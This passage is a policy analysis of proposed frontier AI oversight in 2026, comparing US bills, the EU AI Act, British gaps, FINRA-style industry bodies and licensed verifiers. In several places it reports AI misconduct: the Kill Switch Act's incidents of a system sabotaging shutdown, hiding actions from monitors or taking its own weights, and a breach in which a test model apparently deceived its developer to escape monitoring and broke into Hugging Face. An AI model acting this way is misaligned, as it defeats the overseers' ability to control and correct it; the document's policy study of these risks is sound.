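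Her objection to the deadline seems even stronger. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, or 30 models a year in total, and CAISI has three teams that need six weeks per model. The teams can finish 26 evaluations a year, so four models would reach the public unevaluated. The developers could increase that number, even by accident, by submitting their models at the same time. Fatima Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, or funding that keeps up with the number of evaluations. The extension would need a firm limit, as would decisions on licences.

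OpenAI also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Losing government customers would hurt developers, but the rule as worded requires only that an evaluation take place, whatever its result, so a developer could reject CAISI's main recommendation and still sell to the government.

In a later post, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation and for governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. It wrote that safety should come first if developers could not meet some of these bars without slowing down. This goes further in principle than the June plan, but OpenAI still presents the June plan as the path to a federal framework. Under that plan, only the developer can stop a particular model.

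### What Anthropic's draft bill changed

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately pitched a draft bill to members of Congress. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. As reported, though, the bill's power to stop a model is much narrower than the framework's broadest options.

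| | Framework, June | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to stop a model | Missing or inadequate reports and evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Source of the danger | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control or automated research | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control |
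| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who pays evaluators | Public or pooled funding suggested | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | Kept, unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Some overridden |

Anthropic's framework recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the figures in themselves are not a retreat. The important changes are that the risk must be imminent and that procedural failings are no longer listed as reasons for stopping a model. A developer might still be fined for skipping an evaluation, but by these accounts the government could not keep its models off the market for it.

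Dropping automated research is easier to defend, since faster research does harm only through what it leads to. The override of state laws is difficult to reconcile with the framework. Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not displace state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds" the strongest measures the company proposed. A bill without the procedural grounds for blocking a model does not seem to meet that standard.

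The draft would protect developers well against political retaliation. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and no other department, agency or official could impose one. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* praises this kind of limit. It argues that the threshold for government action should be as clear as possible, because grey areas let officials act arbitrarily. It also argues that the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge.

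Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, CNA reports. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the Commerce secretary issue an emergency order without first going to a judge. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading developers have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still apply, since the draft concerns future harm, but a judge would have to rely on a forecast.

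### A model that might help make a bioweapon

Suppose a new model can answer difficult questions about viruses, and evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that it would give a trained biologist significant help in making a dangerous pathogen. If it would, they estimate a 1 percent chance each year that somebody uses it in an attack that kills thousands. The overall chance is therefore 0.3 percent a year. These figures are invented, and real evaluators would be much less sure of them.

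The possible harm is far above 50 deaths, the draft's most precise number, so that number does not help the judge. The judge would have to decide what the government must prove. If the government must show that the model probably gives significant help, it loses, because the chance of that is only 30 percent. If the judge treats the uncertainty as part of the risk, the government need only show that a 0.3 percent chance of thousands of deaths is the kind of risk the bill describes.

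The government would also have to show that the risk was imminent. An attack with a 0.3 percent chance of happening in the next year is not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. Even if the evaluators became 90 percent sure that the model gave significant help, the yearly chance of an attack would be only 0.9 percent. On this reading, the government could stop a model during a cyberattack but would have to wait for signs of an actual plot before stopping one that could help make a bioweapon.

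A judge might read "imminent" more broadly. Courts applying the federal hazardous waste law have held that a danger can be imminent if it exists now, even if the harm may come much later. A model that anyone can already ask for help would arguably qualify. Congress could settle the question by defining imminence this way, but no account of Anthropic's draft suggests that it does.

The uncertainty also matters before a case reaches court. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to Commerce. A team that saw a 30 percent chance of a serious biological danger might reasonably conclude that the term did not cover this. If the developer were paying the team, the team would have another reason to read the term narrowly.

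Cato's worry about grey areas is still a good argument against simply lowering the threshold. A threshold of a 0.3 percent chance might cover most frontier models, and an administration could then choose which of them to take to court. An intermediate remedy would reduce this danger. If there were evidence of a serious but unproven biological risk, a judge could limit the model to vetted customers for perhaps 90 days while evaluators ran further tests, and the government would have to seek the same limit for any model that performed similarly. The developer would lose sales if the restriction turned out to be a mistake, but the restriction could be reversed.

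### The Senate draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader power than the one in Anthropic's draft. They were aiming to let the government block the release of models deemed unsafe, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The main negotiators were the Senate majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman, Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

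Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors to test products. This would help with the virus model, because officials could ask the developer for its biology tests and safeguard results. A developer that had never looked for the danger would struggle to show that it had been careful. Developers would then have to produce evidence much as they would under a licence, although the government would have to start the process. However, nobody had settled what "reasonable" would mean, and Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

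Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

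Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the government's order on its own servers. The government would have no switch of its own, but officials would check compliance through audits, operational data or inspections. Orders would have to be proportionate, so a company might first have to limit access, reduce a model's computing power or disable one capability. Shutting down a model on the developer's servers would stop an agent that relies on it, even if the agent had already broken into somebody else's computers, because the agent needs the model for each new step. It would not stop a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere.

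An order would require a "covered incident". Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended. These thresholds for deaths and damage are much lower than those in Anthropic's draft, but they apply only to harm that has already happened. The virus model would not trigger an order while experts disagreed about what it could do. It might not trigger one even after an attack, because a model that answers a terrorist's questions is arguably doing what its user intended.

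| Proposal | What would allow the virus model to be stopped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer or evaluator finds a significant risk; a missing or inadequate evaluation would at least hold back the developer's next model |
| OpenAI's plan | The developer decides to hold it back |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge finds the risk foreseeable and imminent |
| Senate draft | The government deems the model unsafe, subject to a court challenge |
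| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred |
| Licence before release | The developer has not shown that the model is safe enough |

The Kill Switch Act would also fail to cover much of the Hugging Face breach, the incident that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties, whereas the breach began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Under OpenAI's June plan, companies would similarly report critical incidents only if they involved deployed models. Anthropic's framework comes closer to covering the breach, because it would require a developer to report a model that deceived it to escape monitoring. But the deception would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI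 could have argued that the breach did not qualify.

The bill's test for which systems it covers may also leave out new models. A system is covered only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year, so if each version counts as a separate system, some models might be replaced before the bill ever applies to them. The department could perhaps correct this, because the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would have it update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

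Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the sponsors' text is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The publicity may still have affected when they introduced it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He expects companies to treat the government's standard as a "false baseline of safety" and stop there instead of competing to be safer.

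That could happen with detailed safety standards, but the ability to switch off a model is a poor example, since the largest developers can already do it. Anthropic did so within hours when the government restricted Fable. Thierer's warning that officials are likely to misuse the power is more serious. The decision would belong to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, and the penalty for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day. A company that suspected a political motive would have to obey the order while contesting it.

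### After the midterms

Congress had enacted none of these powers by the start of December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled in September and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Cruz later spoke of finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

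The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted the House to pass it in the short session before the new Congress meets in January. If Congress does not pass it by then, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, will co-chair a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety.

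Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They still cannot make law alone. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. To override a veto, with all members voting, it would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate.

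Democrats also disagree about what they want. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals ranging from enforceable federal standards to a bank-style charter for AI companies. According to the article, the filibuster favours bipartisan bills such as the Kill Switch Act, and the annual defence bill could carry measures that the president might otherwise veto. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring likewise expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

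The part of Anthropic's draft that protects companies from the president may be the hardest to get him to accept, because it would replace a power his administration has already used with one that requires a judge. Cato wants Congress to limit executive power over AI and counts on a presidential veto to stop heavier regulation, but the president could also veto those limits.

### What the European Commission can do

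The European Union already has the power to take a model off the market. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", though the developer may dispute this. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

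Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a specific danger.

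If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requiring any of these measures, it may open a dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses information, access or a required measure up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

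The virus model would probably be treated differently in Europe than under Anthropic's draft bill. A 30 percent chance that a model gives significant help with a pathogen could well raise a serious concern. The Commission would not have to show that an attack was imminent or get a judge's permission first, although the developer could challenge its decision in the EU's courts. The Commission's weakness is speed, because information requests, an evaluation and a dialogue could together take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

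It is unclear how much the Commission has used these powers since August, partly because the Act does not require it to announce when it requests documents or starts an evaluation. Unannounced requests could still lead developers to fix problems, but the public could not judge whether they had. The Act also has much the same gap as the American proposals, since it generally exempts research on models before they reach the market. The Commission would have had trouble using it to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

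### The gaps in British law

Britain has a well-regarded testing institute but no comparable law. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons business committee lists gaps including access to models, verification of developers' claims about them, and the power to stop a model.

Two months earlier, the AI Security Institute reportedly did not get early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and had no power to require it. Verification is a separate problem from access, because a developer can grant access to a model and still decide for itself what result would be unacceptable. An outside body would have to test all developers' models against the same threshold to determine whether they kept their promise not to release unsafe ones.

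Filling only one of these gaps would not achieve much. If the British institute had only a right of access, it could warn about a release but not stop it, which is the position OpenAI proposes for CAISI. Ministers with the power to stop models but no right to examine them would have to rely on the developer's account or on leaks. The simplest way to connect the two powers would be to borrow the idea of procedural violations from Anthropic's framework and bar a developer from offering a frontier model in Britain until the institute had tested it. Officials could then act against a developer that skipped testing without having to prove that its model was dangerous.

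A developer might respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. Apple and Meta have both withheld AI products from the European Union and blamed its rules, and Britain is a much smaller market. The government elected in 2024 had promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, so the committee, in calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill, is partly asking ministers to keep that promise. A firm deadline for the institute's tests would reduce the burden of compliance on developers, provided the institute had enough staff to meet it.

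## An industry body under government supervision, modelled on FINRA

A government can leave most of the rule-writing and testing to a body that developers fund, while keeping the power to overrule it. The United States has regulated stockbrokers this way since the 1930s, and in 2026 several people proposed the same arrangement for frontier AI. Companies must join such a body, usually called a supervised self-regulatory organisation, and a government agency must approve its rules and penalties.

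### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that licenses American brokers and monitors trading for manipulation, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Every brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants Congress to copy the model for AI, notes that the SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

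If a firm sells risky bonds to retired customers as safe investments, FINRA can examine its records, order it to repay the customers, fine it, suspend it, or bar it from the business permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

FINRA has a fast and a slow route for changing its rules. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. To rewrite a rule completely, FINRA must first take comments and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

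### What Hassabis proposed

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI on FINRA's model. Most of the money would come from industry, so that the body could hire top specialists and pay for computing power. It would work in stages:

1. Developers voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release.
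2. The body tests the models for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories. Developers also work with it on serious flaws that appear after release.
3. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

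The third stage would create a licence, although Hassabis does not call it one. He doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough to make compulsory. If the board decided, a body funded by the developers would choose when they had to pass the tests. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its own biology tests also suggests that developers could argue for years that the tests were not yet robust.

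The electricity industry took decades to make the same change. American utilities founded a reliability council in 1968 and wrote voluntary standards for the grid. In 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that operators had violated those standards. Congress made such standards compulsory only in 2005. A commentary from the think tank CEPA recommends the resulting arrangement for AI, in which the industry body writes and enforces the standards, while a federal commission approves them and can request new ones.

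It is unclear how independent Hassabis's board would be. TechCentral describes a majority-independent board of technical experts, but Hassabis himself writes only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The 30 days are a maximum, which is also a weakness of the June executive order.

His definition of a frontier model may also leave out dangerous models. The body would update the qualifying benchmark scores as AI improves. If it raises them, a model that could help someone make a pathogen might no longer count as a frontier model, although it would be just as dangerous as before.

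### Thomas's statute and Google's white paper

Thomas published his plan in April, before Hassabis published his. He would have Congress create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain levels of computing, revenue and research spending to join an industry body. He would build that body out of the Frontier Model Forum, to which every major American developer except xAI already belongs. Developers would lend the body safety researchers to help write the technical rules.

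To illustrate the plan, he describes a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer must submit further test results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to add safeguards or the body blocks the release. If the developer releases the model without finishing the process, the body can suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. The agency can go to court itself if the body fails to act.

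Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article, proposes much lighter duties at first. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would confirm to the body that it had followed its own published safety framework. An auditor would check once a year whether it had done so, using a fixed set of documents. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report and sent it to the body in confidence. Audits might examine the models themselves only after the body had adopted technical standards.

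At first, a developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it faithfully. But Google's definition of a frontier model is better than Hassabis's. It would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and soon replace that with a test of whether the model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model that met this test would still count as frontier after others had overtaken it.

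| | Hassabis | Google | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary at first | Developers of frontier models | Compulsory by statute |
| Board | Includes independent experts | Independent directors and industry | One seat per member, plus independent directors |
| Before release | Voluntary tests, later a compulsory pass | Developer confirms that it followed its own framework | Compulsory tests above a risk threshold |
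| Power to refuse a release | Only at the later stage | Not spelled out | Yes |
| Supervisor | Federal, agency not named | An agency with a veto | A new agency with the final say |

### Who supports it, and whether it exists

The plan quickly won support from Hassabis's competitors. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists endorsements from Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box. Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, who generally opposes anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. VandeHei reported that Amodei still preferred a federal agency with power to block releases from the first day.

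The Trump administration also considered an industry body under the SEC, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, so the companies went ahead without it. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

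Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce the standards, and no launch had been confirmed by the start of December.

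### What would give the body licensing power

The planned authority would be a forum with a staff. To become a mediating body that can license models, it would need four things that FINRA has.

- **A statute.** Without one, the body's authority rests on agreements with its members, and a developer that dislikes a decision can resign.
- **Compulsory membership.** As in the two-developer example, one large developer outside the body could undo the agreement for everyone inside it by shipping early.
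- **The right to refuse.** Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, says in TechCentral's article that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He points out that comparable international bodies for banking and money laundering worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.
- **A supervisor that can overrule it.** The agency has to be able to block a model that the body wrongly passed, and to release one that the body held back to protect a member's business.

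Hassabis could reply that a voluntary body is the quickest way to develop good tests, which any later regulator would need. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary body but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. The firmest roadmap would be a statute that set a date. For example, it could make passing the body's tests compulsory after 18 months unless Congress voted for a delay.

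### The antitrust exemption

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied that Congress, not an association of competitors, had to decide whether such dangers justified less competition.

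AI developers would be making much the same argument. They could probably publish a common test without much legal risk. An agreement to keep untested models off the market would be riskier, and an agreement to slow development would be the riskiest, because it directly limits what the companies offer. The fourth stage of Hassabis's plan would therefore be hard to carry out without an exemption. The Trump administration has dismissed the request for one as "moat-digging".

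FINRA can coordinate rivals because Congress put the arrangement into law, but its protection from antitrust suits depends on government supervision. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to two dealers without telling the dealers why. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC did supervise those. An exemption for AI could likewise cover testing standards that the supervising agency had approved, but not an understanding about prices reached at the same meeting.

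### Public power in private hands

The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers fix working hours for their competitors. Four years later the Court upheld a revised scheme in which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission made the final decision. A private body can do most of the regulatory work as long as it remains subordinate to an agency.

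A dispute over horse racing showed how subordinate an industry body must be to its government supervisor. Congress had created a private authority to write safety rules for the sport, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could only check whether those rules were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022, contrasting it with FINRA, whose rules the SEC can change. Congress then gave the FTC power to amend the racing rules. Google's white paper mentions a supervisor's "ultimate veto", which might not be enough under the court's reasoning. Thomas gives his agency the final say over both rules and penalties, partly to meet this requirement.

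In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion, since the firm might go out of business while it waited. A developer refused a licence could make a similar complaint, because a frontier model may be out of date after a few months.

The agency could meet this objection by confirming or reversing each refusal within, say, ten days. A dozen developers would produce few enough refusals to make this feasible, though it could never be done for thousands of brokers. The agency would need its own technical staff, or it would approve whatever the body had decided. The agency's chief would also answer to the president, so the danger of political control that the Fable suspension exposed would remain.

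### Rules that lag behind the technology

Thomas's best argument for an industry body is that it could avoid the slowness of law, which he calls the pacing problem. Under his plan, Congress would decide who had to join and who had the final say, and leave the tests to the body. The body could replace an outdated benchmark immediately through FINRA's fast route, and the supervising agency could suspend the change if it disagreed.

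Deciding which changes are minor is difficult. Lowering the pass mark on a biology test could determine whether a dangerous model reaches the public, even though it looks like an adjustment to a testing protocol. Suppose the body lowers the mark and the agency reverses this 60 days later. If five developers each release a model every two months, about five models will have come out under the weaker rule, and any whose weights have been published cannot be recalled.

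It would be safer to let only stricter rules take effect immediately and to put weaker ones through the slower process. Members could still abuse this by tightening a test a week before a competitor's launch. But the competitor would know it had been harmed and could appeal, whereas the public might never learn that the body had relaxed a test.

Even rules made quickly depend on reliable measurements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist, warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate does not cover a system that changes after it is issued.

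### Odd eighths, Madoff and low fines

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq exchange quoted share prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. Avoiding them kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, so an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap, when the loss could have been as little as $125. The SEC censured FINRA's predecessor in 1996 for failing to police its members, and required it to put more outsiders on its board.

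Two outsiders uncovered the odd-eighths scandal because they could study the dealers' quotes. Under Google's plan, outsiders would not see the audit reports, so they could not check AI companies in the same way. An industry body could keep dangerous biological details secret and still publish each model's scores, the pass mark and the reasons for any exception.

Thomas suggests that Bernard Madoff could hide his fraud because his was one of thousands of firms, and that AI developers could not do the same because there are so few of them. But Madoff was well known, as a former chairman of Nasdaq. FINRA inspected his brokerage, while the fraud was in his investment advisory business, over which FINRA said it had no authority. The SEC did have authority over that business, and it missed the fraud despite repeated and detailed warnings.

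So an industry body can examine one part of a company and miss a danger in another, even when an agency supervises it. An AI body's mandate would therefore have to cover models that developers use only internally, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. Thomas also wants strong whistleblower protections, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office only after Madoff's fraud came to light.

FINRA's critics also call it lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who says some large firms would rather pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than the cost of compliance. The consulting firm SLCG found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokers "restricted" in its first year with the power to do so, although SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault. Still, a body with strong formal powers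 may be reluctant to use them.

### Three thousand members or a dozen

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas thinks the smaller membership would make oversight easier, since the public and the agency could follow every member closely. He accepts that it would also concentrate power.

An AI body with few members could be well funded, but it would depend heavily on each member's fees. If a dozen developers paid $25 million a year each, the body would have $300 million, twenty times the highest published figure for CAISI's budget, and could hire people whom the government cannot afford. FINRA's budget works out at roughly $430,000 per member, so expelling one firm would barely affect its income. The AI body would lose a twelfth of its income by expelling one developer, and probably more if that developer was large and paid higher fees. Expulsion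 would also cut off millions of customers, perhaps including government departments.

The board would also be harder to keep independent. Most brokerages have nobody on FINRA's board. Thomas would give every AI developer a seat, so with 12 members an independent majority would need at least 13 other directors. If the developers voted together, they would have to persuade only one of the 13 to win a vote. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes "composition drift", in which shifting conflicts of interest among the public's representatives gradually turn a board away from the public's priorities. Very little drift would be enough to overcome so narrow a majority. Giving the developers three or four seats to share would be a simple improvement.

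### Regulatory capture and the replies to it

Regulatory capture can make rules too lenient on the companies inside the body or too harsh on those outside it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, fears that outsiders will be harmed and has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents. It supports a limited role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a replacement for public oversight.

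Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would not keep anyone out. That is persuasive about fees, but the content of the rules could still keep newcomers out. For example, Hassabis wants the tests to encourage models whose reasoning people can read. This may well be a good safety rule, but if it became compulsory, it could exclude a newcomer whose design worked differently, and the incumbents on the board would have a commercial reason to vote for it.

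He also replies that companies can capture any regulator and already influence policy through private lobbying. An industry body, he argues, would at least have to publish its proposals, take comments and defend them to an agency. This is a fair point, because a government regulator would need experts from the same few companies and so would also be open to industry influence. But an industry body would give companies more direct influence than lobbying does, because industry directors on its board could vote on proposals themselves instead of having to persuade an official.

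The Council on Foreign Relations article offers a more practical answer by dividing the work according to who pays for it. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Credit rating agencies show why this matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies selling complex securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the public lost trust in the ratings. A levy collected by the government could provide similar independence if developers had no say in how the body spent it.

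### Ending the race and protecting outsiders

A compulsory body could end the race even if the developers controlled it. But they would have no reason to require the extra round of testing in the two-developer example, which leaves each developer worse off by 1 and the public better off by 5.

Whether the body requires that round depends on how much its board cares about people outside the industry. Suppose the board counts developers' losses in full but only a fraction *w* of the public's losses. It will require the extra round if 5*w* > 2, or *w* > 0.4. Independent directors could meet that threshold without being hostile to the industry, but a board that represented only the body's members would have a *w* of zero and would stop at the industry's own standard.

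The board would also have to recognise the loss as a harm. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) criticises the company's plan on this ground. Thomas deliberately leaves job losses and copyright to other laws. A narrow mandate is an advantage for a licence about biological weapons, as it was in the senators' framework. The important question is how much biological risk the body may accept, and the developers should not decide that alone.

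A supervisor with only a veto could not settle it either. If the body proposed a weak test, the agency could reject it, but that would leave the old test in place, or no test at all. The SEC can add to FINRA's rules as well as delete from them. An AI agency with the same power could order the extra round of testing even if every developer on the board voted against it.

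## Licensed private verifiers and liability protection

A government could license several private organisations to check developers, instead of supervising one industry body that every developer must join. These verifiers would compete for work, and officials would regulate them rather than test models themselves. Two early plans share this structure but differ on whether developers must take part.

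### Compulsory and voluntary versions

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every developer has to hire one and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and can lose their licences if their clients miss the target. Officials would have to measure results but would not need to master every new testing technique.

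Self-driving cars crash often enough for officials to compare regulators by their clients' crash rates, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that kind of comparison. Suppose a lenient regulator approves models that each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, while a careful one keeps the chance to 0.1 percent. If each oversees five models for ten years, the careful regulator has a 95 percent chance of seeing no catastrophes, but the lenient one still has a 60 percent chance. Officials would therefore have to judge regulators partly on their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the plan was meant to spare them from needing.

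Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, proposed the voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, the government would license private certifiers. If a developer chose to meet a certifier's standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer in tort, the area of law that covers negligence and defective products. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or deceitfully, or if the certifier found that it had broken the rules. The government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

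Liability protection is worth most to developers against claims for ordinary misuse, such as fraud, because courts can make them pay those claims in full. The public would therefore give up lawsuits over harms that courts handle fairly well, in return for precautions against dangers that courts handle less well. The public could still benefit from this trade if the certifiers were strict. But a developer that expected to win its lawsuits would have little reason to join the scheme.

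### California removed the protection

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's design. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a provision that would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

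Neither protection survived in the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell a jury that it had an audit, but the jury can still decide that the developer was careless.

The law also doesn't require anyone to use a verifier. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity, among other grounds for suspension. Verifiers must report annually on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to publish their findings about individual developers.

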